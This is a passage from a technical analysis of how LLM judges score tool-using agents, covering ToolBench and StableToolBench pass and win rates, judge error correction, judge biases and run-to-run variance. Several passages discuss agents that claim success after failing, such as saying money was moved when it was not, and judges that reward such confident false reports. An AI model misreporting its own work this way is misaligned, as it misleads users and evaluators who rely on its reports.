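When Guo and colleagues deliberately disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools, performance dropped considerably. They scored this experiment with their own improved judge, so the drop doesn't depend on ToolEval's solvability verdicts. Under ToolEval's rules, dead APIs could also raise scores, because an agent that tries every tool without success passes.

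ToolLLaMA's drop may have a third cause. In September 2024, THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), the benchmark's code repository, reported problems in the code that ran ToolLLaMA and updated the results. On the repaired benchmark described below, ToolLLaMA's average score rose from 33.9% to 48.2% step by step and from 46.6% to 54.6% with tree search. If the same problems affected the earlier reproduction, they caused part of the 40% drop, separately from the judge and the APIs.

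So the comparison with the original scores can't show how much the judge distorted the results. The six runs on 200 tasks are better evidence, because the judge gave different solvability verdicts on the same tasks at about the same time, which a decline in the APIs since 2023 can't explain.

### How often was the judge right?

Qin and colleagues had people label runs by three agents on 300 tasks each, and ToolEval's pass verdicts matched their labels 87.1% of the time. Guo and colleagues found much lower agreement when they compared judges with labels from three people on 100 questions about whether a task was solvable and 50 about whether an answer solved the task.

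| Judge | Correct on solvability | Correct on answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro | 82% | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 71% | not tested |

With a sample of only fifty answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 62% to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo judged just three more answers correctly, which isn't enough to establish that it was the better judge of answers. Its lead on solvability is more convincing.

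Even the top of GPT-3.5 Turbo's range is below 87.1%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The two checks measured different things. Qin and colleagues compared final pass verdicts, which include easy cases such as an agent that immediately gives up on a solvable task. Guo and colleagues asked only whether the answer solved the task, which may be the hardest part of the verdict.

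Some agreement is also due to chance. The agents in Qin and colleagues' check had pass rates of 65% to 71%. If the judge and a human each passed about two-thirds of the runs at random, they would agree on about 56% of them. ToolEval's 87.1% agreement is about 70% of the way from 56% to 100%, which is still respectable.

How far 68% is above chance is hard to judge, because it depends on how many of the 50 answers were good. If half were, guessing would get 50%. In the six runs above, the judge marked only about one answer in ten as solved. On a sample like that, a judge that rejected every answer would be right about 90% of the time but useless for comparing agents.

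Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Qin and colleagues were surprised by how often experts disagreed about which of two solutions was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few APIs, while others wanted the agent to cross-check the information with more of them. People probably agree more often on whether a single run succeeded, but they can still disagree when applying ToolEval's pass rules, for instance about whether an agent tried the tools "extensively".

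### How judge errors change a pass rate

Suppose an agent really completes a share *p* of its tasks. The judge passes a share *s* of the true successes, which is called its sensitivity, and fails a share *c* of the true failures, called its specificity. The remaining 1 − *c* of the failures become false passes. The observed pass rate is the sum of the successes that the judge recognises and the failures that it misses:

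observed rate = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

Rearranging gives

observed rate = (1 − *c*) + *p*(*s* + *c* − 1).

The first term is the score of an agent that never completes a task. Because of the second term, the judge shrinks the gap between any two agents to *s* + *c* − 1 times its true size, provided it makes errors at the same rates for both.

If GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68% accuracy applied equally to good and bad answers, the factor would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.36. An agent that never succeeded would score 32%, and one that always succeeded would score 68%. A true lead of 10 points would shrink to 3.6 points, and a developer would need nearly eight times as many tasks (1/0.36²) to detect it as reliably as with a perfect judge. At GPT-4 Turbo's 74%, the factor would be 0.48. These figures are only illustrations, since a single accuracy figure doesn't determine *s* and *c* separately.

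Judge errors tend to raise the measured pass rates of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that passes 90% of successful runs (*s* = 0.9) and fails 70% of unsuccessful ones (*c* = 0.7). This judge overstates any true success rate below 75% and understates any above it.

If the shares of successes (*s*) and failures (*c*) that the judge identifies correctly are the same for every agent and add up to more than 1, the better agent still has the higher expected score. The order can change when the judge wrongly passes a larger share of one agent's failures than another's. In an invented example, a judge recognises 90% of true successes by either of two agents. Agent A completes 50% of its tasks, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of its failures. Agent B completes 45%, but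 the judge wrongly passes 30% of its failures, perhaps because B writes more convincing final messages. The expected pass rate is 50% for A and 57% for B.

- Agent A: 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.50
- Agent B: 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.57

The worse agent's pass rate is seven points higher. Adding more tasks would only make a developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Advani found that some models claim success after a failure far more often than others, so such differences are quite plausible when a judge gives much weight to the closing message.

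### Correcting the pass rate

If a developer knows *s* and *c*, the formula can be solved for the true success rate:

*p* = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. To estimate *s* and *c*, people label a sample of runs that the judge has also scored. For agent B, the correction gives (0.57 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.45, its true pass rate.

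The sample may need to be large. Lee and colleagues calculate that with *s* = 0.9, *c* = 0.7, an observed rate of 0.3 and an unlimited number of judged runs, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That case is unusually favourable because 0.3 is the rate this judge would give an agent that never succeeded, so the interval is cut off at zero. With an observed rate of 0.5, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide from 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900.

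At that point the developer might do better without the judge. An observed rate of 0.5 corresponds to a true success rate of about 33%, and people could estimate the true rate equally precisely by labelling about 340 runs themselves. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is the better use of a fixed number of labels. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right at least 85% of the time to help, so one that is right 68% or 74% of the time never would. At 87.1%, the judge would help only for true success rates between about 29% and 71%.

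Newer judges are stronger, but they don't always meet this requirement. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini met it. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and neither benchmark involves tools.

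Correcting a comparison between agents is even riskier if the developer estimates *s* and *c* on one agent's runs and uses them for every agent. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new runs have a different success rate, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the developer measured *s* and *c* on agent A and applied them to agent B, B's corrected score would be (0.57 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.59, and its false lead would grow from seven points to nearly nine.

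Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. He compared two small models on biology exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that lay entirely in Qwen's favor. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (*s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09) and clearly better on Qwen's (0.38).

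Using separate judge error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the judge less weight when it is inaccurate. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ a lot between models.

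I would be a mistake to treat any of these methods as a repair for individual verdicts.

 They adjust an average, so a developer who wants to debug an agent still doesn't know which of its passes are false.

### A fixed set of solvable tasks

Guo and colleagues repaired ToolBench by deciding in advance which tasks were solvable, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and putting a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. They call the resulting score the solvable pass rate.

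To choose the tasks, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each one was solvable. They write in their paper that "more than two" of the three models had to approve a task, which would mean all three, but they describe a majority vote on the project's website. They kept 765 of the 1,100 tasks. Every agent now gets the same tasks, so a favorable verdict on whether a task is solvable can no longer raise an agent's score.

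The list still contains mistakes. Given the accuracies in the human check, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time if the three models made independent errors, and less often if they tended to make the same ones. An impossible task left on the list penalises an agent that honestly reports it couldn't do the task, while an agent that makes up a result may pass. The selection also changed the mix of tasks, keeping 79% of those that involve a single tool but only 58% of those that involve several.

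The paper and the website both give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for answers labelled "Solved, Unsolved, or Unsure", but the last two values are almost certainly swapped. As written, a failed answer gets half a point and an unsure one gets nothing. ToolLLaMA scored as low as 33.6% on one group of tasks, which under this rule would require the judge to be unsure about a third or more of its answers. In the six earlier runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo was unsure about no more than 11%. Giving unsure answers half a point also makes sense as a replacement for the old random decision, because it produces the same average without the randomness.

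Tree search still outscored the step-by-step method on the repaired benchmark, by 68.1% to 49.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent. ToolBench's original conclusion about the two methods was therefore probably right, even though the evidence for it in the six runs' pass rates came mostly from solvability verdicts.

The ranking of models was less stable. THUNLP-MT found that the first GPT-4 Turbo judge could be unstable, and in May 2024 it rescored the February runs with a newer version. The table shows the four GPT agents that used tree search.

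| Agent | First judge | Newer judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 69.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 68.1% | 63.0% |

The agent in last place moved to first, and the agent in first place moved to third. Many of the gaps are small, and with 765 tasks each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But both judges scored the same runs, so sampling can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo lost 12.6 points and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only 5.1. If each judge had made errors at the same rates for every agent, both should have produced the same order. At least one judge was probably more lenient towards some agents than others, as in the invented example, and the first judge was the same model as the agent it ranked first.

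The published error margins for these scores, between 0.7 and 1.4 points, wouldn't have revealed this. They cover only the variation from having the same model repeatedly judge a single run of each agent.

The virtual server makes the tools more dependable but less realistic. It first looks for a stored response to the agent's call, then tries the real API, and if that fails has GPT-4 Turbo make up a plausible response. Scores barely changed when half of the tools were disabled. A person who checked 50 simulated responses against the documentation found 90% of them reasonable. But a plausible response can still be false, such as a made-up temperature for today, so the judge can check only whether an answer fits what the tools returned, not whether it is true.

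THUNLP-MT later added a judge trained to assess final answers. GPT-4o, working step by step, scored 44.3% with this judge and 32.0% on the solvable pass rate, which GPT-4o itself judged. THUNLP-MT describes the new judge's scores as more stable, but the judge is given only the user's request and the agent's final answer, so it cannot distinguish a bank agent that moved $100 from one that only said it had.

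## Win rates and the preferences of judge models

The win rate is the share of tasks on which a judge model prefers an agent's run to a baseline agent's run. Qin and colleagues added it to ToolBench because the pass rate shows only whether an agent completed a task, not how well. Two bank agents may both move the $100, but one may explain the result more clearly or need fewer calls. The win rate can reflect that difference, but it also depends on the judge's own preferences.

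### How ToolEval picks a winner

When ToolEval compares two runs and only one has a pass label, that run wins. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT compares them and decides on a win, a loss or a tie. The majority verdict counts, as it does for pass labels. Qin and colleagues then count half of the ties as wins. Claude 2, working step by step, won 30.7% of its comparisons and tied 7.5%, so its win rate was 34.4%.

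The judge has six criteria for these decisions.

| Criterion | Which run is better |
|---|---|
| Information richness | The one with the significantly richer answer (similar, sufficient answers tie) |
| Factuality | The one that describes more accurately what it did and what failed |
| Reasoning | The one that explains a failure in more detail |
| Milestones | The one that reached more intermediate goals |
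| Exploration | The one that tried more potentially useful APIs |
| Cost | The one with fewer redundant calls, if both used the same number of APIs |

Factuality is the most valuable of these for the bank. An agent that moves the money and then reports a failure should lose to one that reports the transfer correctly, even though both leave the same balances. Richness is a better criterion for open questions than for transfers, since someone who asked to move $100 may not also want a summary of last month's spending.

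Exploration is harder to defend. It made some sense in ToolBench, where many APIs were broken and an agent had to keep looking for one that worked. But a user who pays for each call would prefer an agent that stops at the first sufficient answer. Extra attempts can also do harm when the tools change things. If the bank also had a tool for scheduling transfers, an agent that tried both tools might move the money twice.

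The cost criterion doesn't correct for this. It applies only when both agents used the same number of APIs, and it counts only repeated calls, so an agent never loses on cost for calling ten different APIs when one would be enough. Anthropic, by contrast, worked to stop its model from searching needlessly.

Qin and colleagues give no weights for the criteria. If one answer is richer and the other more accurate, the verdict depends on how the judge model weighs richness against accuracy, and another model may weigh them differently.

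### Why a win rate doesn't measure success

Suppose the judge has no preferences, so that each agent gets half of the comparisons that the pass labels don't settle. Let *a* be the share of tasks that only the agent passes and *b* the share that only the baseline passes. The agent wins all of *a* and half of the remaining 1 − *a* − *b*, which adds up to 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Tasks that both agents pass cancel out when we subtract one pass rate from the other, so *a* − *b* is simply the agent's pass rate *p* minus the baseline's pass rate *q*:

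win rate = 1/2 + (*p* − *q*)/2.

Two agents that each pass 5% of tasks have a win rate of 50% against each other, and so do two agents that each pass 95%. An agent that passes 60% has a win rate of 60% against a baseline that passes 40%, but only 40% against one that passes 80%.

Changing the baseline can change how agents rank if the judge model has preferences. With a neutral judge, every agent's score moves by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In an invented example, agent A passes 60% of tasks with plain answers, and agent B passes 50% with richer ones. When the baseline fails every task, every pass wins, and if each agent also wins half of the comparisons between failures, A scores 80% and B 75%. When the baseline passes every task, an agent can win only by passing with an answer the judge prefers. If the judge prefers A's passing answers 30% of the time and B's 50%, A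 scores 18% and B 25%.

ToolBench and StableToolBench both compare every agent with GPT-3.5 Turbo working step by step. A stronger baseline might change the agents' rankings.

The win rate can also rank agents mainly on tasks they failed. In one ToolBench group of 100 tasks that each need several tools, Claude 2 with tree search passed 28 tasks but had a win rate of 65%. At most 28 of those wins can come from tasks it passed, so at least 37 come from tasks that both Claude 2 and the baseline failed. Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, passed 46 tasks with tree search, 18 more than Claude 2, but had a lower win rate of 63%.

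Comparing failed runs has some use, because an agent that found the hotel but not the cat facts did more than one that found neither. Vicuna and Alpaca passed no tasks and won no comparisons, even though the baseline failed about 60% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect a worthless run. But the bank's customer still hasn't had the money transferred, even if the agent explains the failure in detail.

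### One benchmark, two rankings

Guo and colleagues changed the win rate along with the pass rate. Their solvable win rate covers only the 765 tasks they kept as solvable. An attempt that solves the task beats one that doesn't, and GPT-4 Turbo decides all other cases. The baseline, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo working step by step, has a solvable pass rate of 46.6%.

The table's "neutral" column gives the win rate each agent would have if the judge had no preference among the remaining pairs, calculated from the pass rates with the formula above. The last column shows the difference between the actual and neutral win rates.

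| Agent | Pass rate | Win rate | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 53.1 | 71.3 | 53.3 | +18.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, tree search | 60.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | +13.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), step by step | 48.2 | 61.7 | 50.8 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), tree search | 58.5 | 64.7 | 56.0 | +8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), tree search | 63.0 | 64.7 | 58.2 | +6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), tree search | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.8 | +2.0 |
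| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), step by step | 48.8 | 51.2 | 51.1 | +0.1 |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 46.6 | 47.7 | 50.0 | −2.3 |
| ToolLLaMA, step by step | 33.9 | 31.2 | 43.7 | −12.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo working step by step has the highest win rate but only the fifth-highest pass rate. The June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with tree search has the highest pass rate, about 10 points above GPT-4 Turbo's, but its win rate is nearly 7 points lower. With 765 tasks, both gaps are probably too large to be sampling error.

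GPT-4 Turbo solved at most 53.1% of the tasks, so at least 18 points of its win rate come from tasks it didn't solve. We estimate that when the decision was left to the judge, it chose GPT-4 Turbo about 69% of the time if GPT-4 Turbo and the baseline succeeded on largely the same tasks, or about 86% if their successes were independent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with tree search, the same two assumptions give 58% and 63%.

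GPT-4 Turbo may deserve this result. A stronger model could give fuller answers and get further on tasks it didn't finish, and the pass rate measures neither. The values in the last column mostly rise with the strength of the model, as expected if the judge were rewarding real quality.

The judge was also a GPT-4 Turbo model, though, and may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The two largest differences belong to GPT-4 Turbo, and the next two to GPT-4. Self-preference would probably produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

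The error could also be in the pass rate. The judge may have failed some of GPT-4 Turbo's good answers or passed some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bad ones. The pass rates were in the same order with an earlier judge, at 60.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 68.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that judge was also a GPT-4 Turbo model and could have made the same errors.

ToolEval's criteria might contribute to the reversal, because tree search explores more but also repeats itself more. But tree search lowers the difference for both GPT-4 models and raises it for ToolLLaMA and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the method alone doesn't explain the reversal. The published scores can't establish the cause, but human labels or a judge from another developer on the same runs could help.

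Guo and colleagues had three people label 50 comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of judge that ToolBench originally used, matched the human verdict on 56% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 69%, so we can't distinguish this judge from a coin flip. GPT-4 Turbo matched 78%, with an interval of about 65% to 87%. This is clearly better than chance, but its true rate of disagreement with people may still be as high as about a third.

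Qin and colleagues found 80.3% agreement between people and the ChatGPT judge. They checked only one pairing, ChatGPT with tree search against ChatGPT working step by step, on 300 tasks. Tree search won twice as often as it lost, and the pass labels settled some of the comparisons, which probably made agreement easier. The 80.3% figure doesn't show that the judge could choose between two runs that had both passed.

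### Position

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in models that judge chatbots, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff recount in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The judges favoured answers based on their position and length, and they favoured their own answers. Most later research also uses chatbot answers, so its figures are only a rough guide to how judges treat agents' runs.

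To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. The order could once shift a win rate by up to 25 percentage points, according to early work by Wang and colleagues cited in *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026).

Newer judges show much less position bias on average. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. The difference was no more than 0.04 for any judge. This is an easy test, since a judge may notice that the answers are identical and call a tie. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also reports small effects, with an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language models they tested hardly changed their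 verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

Some cheap judges still show position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare text summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts and had little overall preference for either position.

Haiku 4.5 was also one of the three Anthropic models with the low average in *Reliability without Validity*, so a judge's position bias seems to depend on what it compares. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. This matters for ToolEval because the pass labels decide the pairs with an obvious difference, and the judge compares the closer ones.

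### Length and formatting

A judge has a length bias if it prefers an answer that is longer but no better. Soumik tested for this with 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. To test for a formatting bias, Soumik used pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bold type and bullet points. In the table, 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or the formatted answer.

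| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With so few pairs, the small negative values may be due to chance, but the large positive ones are not. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two agents that make identical tool calls could therefore get quite different win rates if only one of them uses bullet points.

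*Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in its 21 judges, which all scored below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. The paper warns against generalising from this result because it used one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding, so they are probably better evidence of what happens when an agent pads its answers.

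An agent can pad its trajectory as well as its reply. KC defines trajectory-length bias as the share of cases in which a judge prefers a run with redundant repeated steps to the same run without them. KC proposes this test but reports no results for it, and the text results in *BabelJudge* come from a single small judge. The bias would also be hard to identify in ToolEval, because its judge is instructed to prefer richer answers and more exploration and may favor a longer run for that reason.

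### Self-preference

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model that chooses its own answer may be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. They had two other models score answers from 20 models to 100 prompts, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own:

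self-preference = *ρ*<sub>own</sub> − *ρ*<sub>other</sub>.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against 43.4% for other models' answers, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, −0.229, meaning it favoured other models' answers over its own. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear preference. These figures depend on how the two scoring models sorted answer pairs into equal and unequal quality. Three human experts broadly supported that sorting, agreeing with it 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

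*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies greatly overstated how much judge models prefer their own answers. Those studies counted how often a judge chose its own answer when it was the worse one. But a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's equally bad answer and measured how much the judge's preference changed. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

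The remaining self-preference was uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the largest Qwen2.5 model still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's. The GPT-4 result is only weak evidence against self-preference as the reason for GPT-4 Turbo's win rate in StableToolBench, because it comes from an earlier model, a different task and fewer than 200 summaries.

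Both studies suggest that developers would have to measure self-preference for each judge and task, because they can't assume that a judge favours itself or correct for the bias with one standard figure.

### Tone and authority

Judges can also respond to how an answer sounds or who supposedly endorses it. Researchers test this by adding a cue that shouldn't matter, such as an invented citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, and checking whether the verdict changes.

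Lukassen and colleagues ran such tests on typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Several models also sided with an answer when told that most people preferred it. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased, so the drop to 42% shouldn't be generalized from typed decision models to all judges.

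*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example of a judge deferring to a supposed expert even though it could inspect the evidence itself. An agent had moved a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But when the prompt included a false warning from an "expert" pre-screening, the judge lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the run.

Judge models may reward agents for confident false reports. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that models often prefer assertive statements even when the statements are wrong, though it gives no figures. Suppose two bank agents both fail to move $100 to savings. One admits it, and the other replies "I moved $100 to savings." ToolEval's factuality criterion favours the honest agent, but a judge swayed by confidence may choose the other. Win rates, like pass rates, would then favour the agents that most often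 claim success after failing.

### How much the countermeasures help

To control for position bias, the developer can run each comparison in both orders and record a tie unless the verdicts agree. This stops position from favouring either agent but doubles the number of comparisons. When the verdicts differ, the developer still doesn't know which run was better, so a judge like Haiku 4.5 would mostly produce ties on close pairs. In Soumik's tests, swapping the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, though Soumik tried so many combinations that this could be chance. Taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons in the same order doesn't remove the bias.

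**Controlling for length.** A length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Soumik mentions this method but doesn't test it, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes length bias as persistent despite such corrections. Controlling for length is also riskier for agents than for chatbots. An agent that skips the transfer has a shorter trajectory than one that makes it, so correcting for trajectory length could remove a real difference in quality.

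Using a judge from another model family prevents the judge from scoring its own answers, but the benefit depends on the judge. In Yang and colleagues' data, it would remove an advantage of 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat and a disadvantage of 0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would not correct a preference for markdown that judges from different families share. If a leaderboard includes agents from every major developer, every strong judge may also belong to the same family as one of the agents.

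A rubric makes the judge assess named qualities separately instead of giving one overall impression. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these won. Among the biased models, this reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained.

Rubrics can also help judges score tool calls, but not always. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores for tool calls with those of a programmatic checker. Rubrics raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent. For another, they helped less overall and lowered agreement on hard requests. Rubrics can also introduce position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of a rubric's options affects the verdict, and the remedy is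 again to vary the order.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has mixed results. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points in Soumik's tests, but it added at most 0.3 points for the tool calls in *AgentJudgeBench*. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning first didn't reliably reduce self-preference and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

Soumik also combined swapping, a rubric and reasoning. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to be sure of. The highest agreement was 71.0%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues cite 81–82% agreement between people on the same benchmark. Ties may have been counted differently in the two figures, but judges probably still have room to improve.

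### When a win rate is worth having

Win rates are most useful when all the agents pass. If two bank agents both complete every transfer, their 100% pass rates can't help a developer choose between them. But one may also warn the customer that a bill is due tomorrow and the checking account is running low, while the other replies only "Done." A judge comparing the two replies can notice that difference, which a yes-or-no score misses. Judges may also be more consistent when comparing two answers than when scoring each on a scale, which Yang and colleagues describe as a general advantage of the method.

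The preferences of judge models matter most in these close comparisons. A developer can limit their effect by first using a programmatic checker to confirm that both agents completed the task, then having a judge compare only those runs, in both orders and with criteria that fit the product. A bank, for example, would probably drop exploration as a criterion and keep factuality. Reporting this win rate separately from the success rate would also prevent an agent's good explanation from making up for a transfer it never made.

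## Why the same run can get different verdicts

A pass rate or win rate can change when a developer repeats an evaluation with the same agent, tasks and judge. The agent may take different steps the second time, and a judge model can give different verdicts on the same stored trajectory. These causes have different remedies, so the developer has to know which occurred.

### The 23 LiveMCPBench evaluations

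LiveMCPBench gives agents 95 tasks to complete with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and a judge model decides whether each run succeeded. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated one agent, MiniMax-M2.7, 23 times with the default settings. Its scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

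According to the paper's appendix, all 23 runs were complete reruns, so the agent's trajectories varied. The grading criteria varied too, because for each task the software has a model write a new list of key points, then has gpt-4.1-mini check the trajectory against them. It uses the steps that people wrote for the task only if it fails to generate key points. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't rescore stored trajectories, so their results can't show how much of the 18.9-point range came from the judge, although one passage in the paper attributes such spreads solely to the evaluation.

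A different judge might have given steadier scores. The benchmark's paper, *LiveMCPBench* (2025), recommends DeepSeek-V3-0324 instead of gpt-4.1-mini. The paper's main metric is the success rate from a single run, which looks risky given these results.

The range overstates the typical difference between two runs because it tends to grow with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs picked at random differ by about 6 points on average, which is still enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked agents.

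The standard deviation may also be a clue to the cause. If the 95 tasks succeed or fail independently, it should be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. It would reach 4.7 only if every task had the same 69.4% chance of a pass, and most benchmarks have some tasks that an agent nearly always passes or fails. The observed 5.4 could be above the limit by chance, but something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a broken tool or a change to one of the models.

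### The agent and its tools

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. In an agent's run, one different token can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call affects what the agent does next.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation without a judge. They had coding agents try to fix 500 software problems and scored the fixes with unit tests. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, temperature and agent software ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Trajectories for the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

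An average score can hide much of this inconsistency. The agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

The tools can vary as well. A search engine may return new results, or a booking service may be down for an hour. An outage can lower the scores of all the tasks that need that tool, so adding tasks to the same run doesn't average it out. Guo and colleagues' virtual server for ToolBench reduces this problem by reusing stored responses. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't separately measure the effect of changes in the tools.

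### The judge's own sampling

A judge model writes its verdict token by token, so asking it again can produce a different one. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three judges each compare the same chatbot conversations three times with identical settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict on that pair. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict all 50 times, but on one pair 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which was possible because the models could also call a tie.

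These pairs were deliberately close in quality, so the average is probably too high for ordinary comparisons. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the flips.

Judges can be much more consistent when they answer a narrow question about an agent's run. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when repeated verdicts always match. Alpha was 0.907 for judging whether an agent selected the right tools, compared with 0.563 for Qwen 3 on the chatbot conversations.

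### Why temperature zero isn't enough

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output identical every time but often doesn't. Yagubyan's two judges still had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, down from 13.3% and 13.9%. For Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents, temperature zero didn't reduce the spread, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's score with one set of agent software from 31.4% to 20.4%.

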